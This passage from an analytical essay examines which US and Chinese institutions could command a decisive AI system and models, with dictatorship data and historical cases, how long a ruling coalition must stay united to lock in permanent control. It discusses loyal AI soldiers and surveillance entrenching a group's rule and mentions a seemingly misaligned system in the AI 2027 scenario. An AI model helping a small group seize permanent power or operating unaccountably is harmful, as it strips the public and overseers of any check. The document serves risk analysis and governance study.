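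These powers let the Force study, coordinate and recommend. It is supposed to consider what the government can do under its existing authority, according to STL.News' *Trump Creates ‘Super Intelligence Force’ for AI Policy* (2026). Nothing in the public accounts suggests that it can license, seize or hold a model. Its influence comes from its members, who run agencies that do have such powers, and from its access to the president. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat, has criticised it for lacking a durable strategy authorised by Congress.

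Several agencies have a stronger practical claim to a decisive system than the Force does.

| Agency | What it already has | Where it overlaps with others |
|---|---|---|
| Pentagon | Contracts with laboratories, classified networks, weapons | The National Security Agency (NSA) belongs to it but is also an intelligence agency |
| Director of national intelligence | The main intelligence budget, and a direct line to the president | Coordinates the agencies but doesn't run their operations |
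| Commerce Department | Export licences, and AI testing and standards | Intelligence agencies and the Pentagon advise it on exports |
| Energy Department | Nuclear weapons laboratories and very large computers | Designs warheads that the Pentagon deploys |

The NSA shows how hard it would be to separate the claims. It has some of the government's best hackers and code makers, who could help protect a model's weights or take somebody else's. Clayton sets its intelligence priorities, but its director reports to Hegseth and also leads the military's Cyber Command. If the president gave the system to "the NSA", both Hegseth and Clayton could claim to be in charge.

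The known disagreements are about buying and using models. For example, the NSA reportedly began using Anthropic's Mythos model while the Pentagon was removing Claude. Commerce has export powers, but the press accounts, which may be incomplete, name none of its officials among the Force's leaders. No public report describes Clayton and Hegseth competing to command an AI system, though their different approaches could lead to conflict. Clayton has said that he expects rules to develop through dialogue and has pointed to how the Federal Reserve and his old commission manage risk, while Michael and Hegseth dealt with Anthropic by ultimatum. But this is conjecture, and the president can dismiss both men.

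The 1946 Act helped Truman refuse the generals because it made civilian custody the default, which would stand unless they persuaded him to change it. Without such a law, the first agency to get access would by default keep the system unless the president took it away. The Pentagon has the best chance of being first because it already runs commercial models on its own networks.

The civilians of 1948 also had the experts working for them, because the Los Alamos scientists were employed by the Commission. Today most AI experts work for the companies, so a new civilian agency would have to hire them or rely on them. Congress would also need an independent source of information, like the Joint Committee that discovered how the Pentagon was loading weapons in Europe. In June 2026 Trump ordered arrangements for the government to examine advanced models before their release, according to Crowell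 & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), but they are voluntary.

### Party, army and companies in China

On paper, China has already settled who commands. Mao Zedong wrote in 1938 that the Party commands the gun, and the Party's constitution still requires absolute Party leadership of the army. The Central Military Commission directs the armed forces, and under its "chairman responsibility system" the chairman has the final say. Xi Jinping is both chairman and the Party's general secretary, so a quarrel between the army and a civilian ministry over an AI system would ultimately go to him.

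Xi has had trouble trusting the army. Of the seven men on the commission in October 2022, five had lost their posts or come under investigation by the end of January 2026. That month the defence ministry announced an investigation of Zhang Youxia, the senior vice chairman, and Liu Zhenli, the chief of the joint staff. The army's newspaper accused them of undermining the chairman responsibility system. Outsiders don't know what the two men did, and no public evidence connects the purge with AI. Xi might welcome AI systems that need fewer officers, though that is a guess about his motives.

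The Party also has more ways to control companies than the US government. The Company Law requires firms to support Party organisations on their premises, and the National Intelligence Law of 2017 requires organisations to assist intelligence work. Since 2021 a state-backed investor has owned 1% of ByteDance's main Chinese subsidiary and can appoint one of its three directors. In 2020 regulators stopped the stock market listing of the payments company Ant two days before trading was due to start. A Chinese laboratory that refused an army contract would be very unlikely to win in court as Anthropic did in California.

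A state can control a company without knowing about its best model. In 2023, seven Chinese agencies jointly issued rules on generative AI that require security assessments for many services offered to the public, but exempt systems that a firm develops and uses without offering them to the public in China. The rules therefore don't cover a laboratory's internal model, although the security services could demand to see it if they knew about it. In March 2025, the press reported travel restrictions on some employees of the AI company DeepSeek, which suggests that officials understood how much they needed the engineers.

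The agencies behind the 2023 rules have overlapping responsibilities, and some of them probably compete for influence over AI. It is unknown whether they disagree about who would command a decisive system. Xi would normally settle such a dispute, but he has no publicly known successor, and a struggle could begin if he died or fell ill before deciding.

China had such a struggle after Mao died in September 1976. The radical leaders later called the Gang of Four had great influence over newspapers and propaganda. Less than a month after Mao's death, Hua Guofeng, the new leader, had them arrested with the help of Wang Dongxing, who commanded the leadership's guards. Their influence over the press did not help them, because the guards took orders from Wang. In a future succession, whoever maintains the AI system that protects the leaders could have the kind of power Wang had.

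## How long the coalition must hold

Hua Guofeng and Wang Dongxing had the Gang of Four arrested in October 1976, but they did not keep power for long. Wang resigned from the Party leadership under pressure in February 1980. Deng Xiaoping and his allies had Hua replaced as premier that September and as Party chairman in June 1981. If Hua and Wang had made their control permanent within three years of the arrests, Deng would have been too late to remove them.

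A group that won command of a decisive AI system would need to stay united only until its control no longer depended on its members' unity. After that, a quarrel among them couldn't undo what the group had done.

### The risk of a split

A split means that members stop acting together, whether some expel the others, walk out or take the system for themselves. In the simplest model, the risk of this is the same every year. If the yearly risk is $h$, the chance that the group stays together for $T$ years is

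$$(1-h)^T .$$

If the coalition has a 20% risk of breaking up each year, it has a 51% chance of lasting three years and an 11% chance of lasting ten. With a yearly risk of 5%, its chance of lasting ten years is 60%.

The risk of the coalition breaking up would vary from year to year, so its chance of holding for several years is the product of its chances for each year. If the risk is 5% in most years but 40% in the year of victory, the chance of holding for three years that include the victory is 0.95 × 0.6 × 0.95, or 54%, compared with 86% if the risk stayed at 5%. In this example, the year of victory reduces the coalition's chance of holding about as much as ten ordinary years would.

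The risk of a split probably jumps at victory, because the allies no longer need one another against a common enemy, and a faction that expects the winners to make their control permanent must act immediately or never. The risk can also jump when a gain in capability lets one member do without the others, or when a succession leaves members unsure whom the new leader will keep. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2018) conclude in *How Dictatorships Work* that the death of a dictator who had concentrated power in his own hands is especially likely to cause a crisis.

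AI might also fit more turmoil into each year. Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* argues that faster thinking would speed up the social changes and inventions behind most wars and shifts of power. If one year brought ten years' worth of crises, a coalition with a 5% risk of breaking up in an ordinary year would have about a 60% chance of surviving that year.

### How long dictatorships last

The best evidence on how long a ruling coalition lasts comes from dictatorships. *Autocratic Breakdown and Regime Transitions* (Geddes, Wright and Frantz, 2014) identifies 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010. It defines a regime by the rules, often unwritten, that determine who can belong to the small group making the most important decisions. By this definition, Egypt's regime continued after President Sadat's assassination, when Hosni Mubarak took over from within the same inner circle.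 Iran's regime ended when clerics replaced the Shah, although the country remained a dictatorship.

The median authoritarian regime lasted 14 years. The median was eight years for military regimes, in which officers rule together, and for personalist ones, in which one person has most of the discretion. Regimes run by a dominant party lasted much longer, about as long as the median unbroken period of dictatorship, which is 23 years. Abandoned Footnotes, a blog that uses different data, estimates that half of the regimes in which a narrow elite picks the leader, such as communist ones, end within about 17 years.

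The 2014 data also give yearly rates, which can go straight into the formula.

| Yearly risk | What the rate measures | Chance of lasting 1 year | 3 years | 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | End of a monarchy | 98% | 94% | 82% |
| 5% | Removal of a monarch | 95% | 86% | 60% |
| 13% | End of a military regime | 87% | 66% | 25% |
| 20% | Removal of a military ruler (highest estimate) | 80% | 51% | 11% |

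Neither kind of rate measures splits exactly. A ruling group can purge half its members without the regime ending, so the regime figures probably undercount splits. The ruler figures include some rulers who fell while the rest of the group stayed united, and omit purges that rulers carried out.

Some causes of these regimes' collapse would threaten a winning laboratory or state much less. According to *Paths to Power*, Majalla's review of a later book by Geddes, Wright and Frantz, about a quarter of autocracies end with an election, and economic crises often hasten their fall. A group with a decisive AI system could avoid elections it might lose, and would probably be very rich.

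But the stakes would also be higher, and members who lost power would have worse alternatives. Military regimes negotiate their way out of power more often than other dictatorships do, and the usual explanation is that officers can return to their military careers. Someone who lost command of a superintelligence would have no comparable career to return to. A yearly risk of breakup between 3% and 20% seems defensible, which gives the coalition an 11% to 74% chance of lasting ten years.

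### How collective leaderships narrowed

Small groups that took power together are a more direct comparison, but there are few good cases, and historians tend to remember the ones that ended dramatically.

When Stalin died in March 1953, his heirs promised collective leadership. They arrested Beria within four months, and Georgy Malenkov lost the premiership in February 1955. In June 1957 most of the Presidium tried to dismiss Nikita Khrushchev, who insisted that only the much larger Central Committee could dismiss him. Marshal Zhukov used military aircraft to bring its members to Moscow, where they sided with Khrushchev and expelled his main opponents from the leadership. Khrushchev dismissed Zhukov four months later and became premier in March 1958.

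Nikita Khrushchev took five years after Stalin's death to become the dominant leader, and his colleagues removed him in October 1964. The next leading trio, Leonid Brezhnev, Alexei Kosygin and Nikolai Podgorny, stayed in office together until 1977, although Brezhnev had long been the strongest. The Communist Party kept power throughout.

Rome's two triumvirates each kept all three members for about seven years. The First Triumvirate, an informal pact made around 60 BC, lasted until Crassus's death. The second, formed in 43 BC, stayed whole until just after Octavian's fleet defeated Sextus Pompey, the triumvirs' last major Roman enemy in the west, in September 36 BC. Lepidus then claimed Sicily, but his soldiers deserted to Octavian and he lost his share of power within weeks. Octavian and Antony went to war about four years later.

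Napoleon Bonaparte took power in France in November 1799 with two politicians, Emmanuel Sieyès and Roger Ducos, and the three became provisional consuls. By the end of December, a new constitution had made Bonaparte First Consul, with nearly all the executive power, and both partners had left the consulate.

Octavian and Antony had separate armies and distant provinces, so neither could remove the other quickly. Sieyès was in the same city as Bonaparte and had no troops. People who share one AI system in one set of data centres would be closer to Sieyès's position, unless each could run or stop the system independently.

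### What could make control last

How long a regime takes to become entrenched depends on how quickly it can remove the things that usually end regimes. *AGI and Lock-in* discusses what AI could do about invasion, ageing and death, new technologies that change people's values, and rebellion.

Foreign armies ended Hitler's planned thousand-year Reich after 12 years, and Spanish conquerors and their local allies destroyed the Aztec empire after about a century. Foreign countries can also weaken a regime by example. The economist Bryan Caplan, whom the paper cites, argues that Soviet officials lost faith in their system partly because they could see that people elsewhere were richer and happier. An institution that dominated the whole world would face neither threat. But the winner has to reach that position first, and AI helps it do so only if it really is ahead.

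Succession is a problem because a new leader may want different things. Caplan considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the Soviet Union and communist China. AI might reduce this problem by speeding up medicine enough to prevent ageing, or a leader might leave behind an AI system trained to decide as he would have. However, the researcher Anders Sandberg has estimated that without ageing, the average dictator would have ruled only four years longer.

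Ageing matters little in this estimate partly because something else usually removes a dictator first. Suppose a dictator has a 12% chance each year of being overthrown and a 4% chance of dying. He lasts about six years on average, and preventing his death adds only about two. If loyal AI systems prevent his overthrow instead, he lasts about 25 years. Preventing both would let him rule indefinitely. Loyal AI and life extension are therefore worth much more to a ruler together than separately.

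Loyal AI workers and soldiers would neither join a rebellion nor stand aside for one, and a group with a large enough advantage in force would defeat everyone else. The paper considers assigning an AI system to watch each person. In 2022 it cost about \$10 an hour to rent eight chips with roughly as much computing power as a human brain, by one estimate, and the price of computing power has historically fallen fast. Forethought thinks much less surveillance would probably be enough.

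A regime can also survive while its aims drift. To prevent this, an AI institution could regularly reset the systems that do the daily work, besides consulting stored copies of its original systems. It could have many copies vote, so that a random change in one would not affect the result. If some argument kept changing the systems' values, the institution could stop them from considering it. Forethought is less confident in these methods than in an institution's ability to store its aims accurately or defend a dominant position. It also says that AI with the necessary properties might arrive later than AGI.

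*AGI and Lock-in* argues that lock-in is feasible, but says that perhaps almost nobody would choose to build an institution they couldn't later change. The Cold Takes post *Weak point in "most important century"* calls lock-in one of the weakest points in its author's case for this century's importance, and describes his earlier treatment of it as "pretty hand-wavy". He was defending the idea that societies could stay stable for billions of years. The entrenchment clock depends on a much weaker condition, that the group reaches a point where a quarrel among its members no longer threatens its control.

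A dominant group may not need to secure its rule for centuries in one step. Forethought suggests that it could first secure its rule for a few decades, then use that time to extend this to centuries. Reducing the risk of a split in stages improves the group's chances considerably. If the yearly risk starts at 20% and halves every year, the chance that the group never splits is about 65%. If the risk stays at 20%, the group will almost certainly split eventually. However, the members would have to agree on each step and on who could change each new safeguard.

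### How soon a lead could become domination

Nick Bostrom wrote in *Superintelligence* that the move from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence might take minutes to days, months to years, or decades or longer. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Tom Davidson and Tom Houlden, 2025) estimates about a 60% chance that AI research done by AI would compress more than three years of progress into less than one, and about a 20% chance that it would compress more than ten years into one. These estimates are judgements based on a simple model with very uncertain inputs.

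They are also estimates of how fast AI would improve, which is only one step toward domination. A winner would still have to disarm rivals or make them unable to resist, and may need factories, power stations and robots to do it. Training a new model currently takes months, and building a chip factory takes years. Forethought argues only that the evidence can't rule out an intelligence explosion fast, long and concentrated enough to give one project that much power.

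Uncertainty about the date helps the group a little. Suppose that each year, if the group hasn't split, it has a chance $e$ of completing its entrenchment. Its chance of doing so before it splits is

$$\frac{(1-h)\,e}{h+e-he} .$$

With $e$ at 10%, entrenchment takes ten years on average if nothing interrupts it. If the yearly risk of a split is 20%, the formula gives the group a 29% chance of becoming entrenched before it splits, compared with 11% if entrenchment always took exactly ten years. The formula's figure is higher because entrenchment might come in the first year or two, before the group has had much time to split.

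The order of events matters as much as the total time. The coalition's unity is most at risk if it defeats its rivals while it still needs its engineers and officers, because it then loses its common enemy while its members can still ruin one another's plans. If AI replaces most of those people before the rivals are beaten, the leader will need very few colleagues by the time of victory.

### Many people for years, or a few for months

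The number of people the group needs also affects how long the coalition is likely to hold. Suppose each necessary person has a 2% chance per year of breaking with the others, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one of them breaks away in a given year is then about 33% for a group of twenty and about 10% for a group of five.

| Necessary people | Chance of holding for 1 year | Chance of holding for 5 years |
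|---|---|---|
| 20 | 67% | 13% |
| 5 | 90% | 60% |

So a coalition is likely to fracture if entrenchment is slow and needs many people, while a small group that can entrench itself quickly will probably succeed. In this model, twenty people who need one year have the same chance of success as five who need four. But real people influence one another, so a group of old friends might stay together much longer than the table suggests, and one resignation in a nervous group might cause several more.

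*AI 2027* (2025), a scenario by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four colleagues, illustrates the fast case. A joint committee of company executives and government officials oversees the leading laboratory. Its members split six to four over whether to keep using a system that seems misaligned, and the scenario has a separate ending for each decision. In the more hopeful ending, they slow down, build a system they can trust and command a superintelligence within a year or so.

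With the same 2% annual risk per person, ten members would have an 82% chance of staying together for one year but only a 36% chance for five years. The six who won the vote couldn't safely expel the other four, because six people of nearly equal power would then be vulnerable to another purge. The scenario's committee stays together because it was written that way, so it is no evidence that a real committee would hold.

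A split may also bring entrenchment closer, because a single survivor can decide what to make permanent without the years of argument that twenty people might need. After Antony's death in 30 BC, Octavian ruled as Augustus for more than forty years and built a system of one-man rule that outlived him. Geddes and colleagues found in 2018 that concentrating power in one person makes military-led regimes last longer but shortens the life of party-led ones. A regime run by rival commanders may therefore last longer after one of them wins, but a winner who weakens a working party loses the organisation that kept the regime going.

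Without AI, a regime that depends on one person is still fragile. In personalist dictatorships, leaders fall at about the same rate as regimes end, because there is often nobody to take over. Loyal AI systems could carry out the survivor's wishes after his death, which would remove the main weakness of one-person rule while keeping its speed.

Whether a split narrows or widens power seems to depend on how it ends. Geddes and colleagues found that more than half of the autocratic regimes that broke down were replaced by another autocracy. Democracy followed fewer than one in five of the regimes brought down by force, compared with nearly three quarters of those ended by an election or by insiders changing the rules. The researchers warn that other differences between the countries may explain some of this gap.

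The losers of a factional conflict have a personal interest in whether democracy or autocracy follows. Among leaders who fell together with their regimes, 60% escaped death, prison and exile if democracy followed, but only 27% did if a new autocracy took over. A faction in a winning laboratory that expected to lose might therefore do better to appeal to a court, a legislature or the public than to let its rivals win the internal struggle. It would have to do so while they could still intervene.

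### If several AI powers persist

Some people doubt that either clock will matter much, because they expect several AI powers of similar strength to survive. The leading developers are only months apart, and each new generation of models takes months to train, so the leader may complete only a few rounds of self-improvement before the others start their own. If research also has diminishing returns, the leader will slow down as the others catch up.

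An alliance of rivals could overpower even a leader that stayed ahead. Suppose one laboratory is three months ahead of three equal rivals and everyone's capability doubles every three months. The leader is twice as strong as each rival but weaker than all three together. If capability doubles every month instead, the leader is eight times as strong as each rival and can beat the alliance. This assumes that the rivals cooperate and that their strengths add up.

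Governments outside a national project could also restore a balance. Forethought suggests that they might threaten war, or refuse to supply essential chipmaking equipment, until the leading country shared its model weights. Such threats would work less well against a multilateral project that included the whole chip supply chain. They would also have to come before the leader could defend itself or make its own equipment.

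If several powers survived, each would still have factions. The outside threat would give each power's members a reason to stay together, but defectors could go to a rival power. No power could make its control of the world permanent alone, so the period before entrenchment would continue for as long as the rivalry lasted.

The powers might instead agree to end their rivalry by dividing the world's resources, and perhaps those of space, according to their strength. They could use AI to enforce the agreement. This would make a small group of powers, rather than one winner, permanently dominant. Each power's signatories would have to stay in command at home until the agreement took effect.
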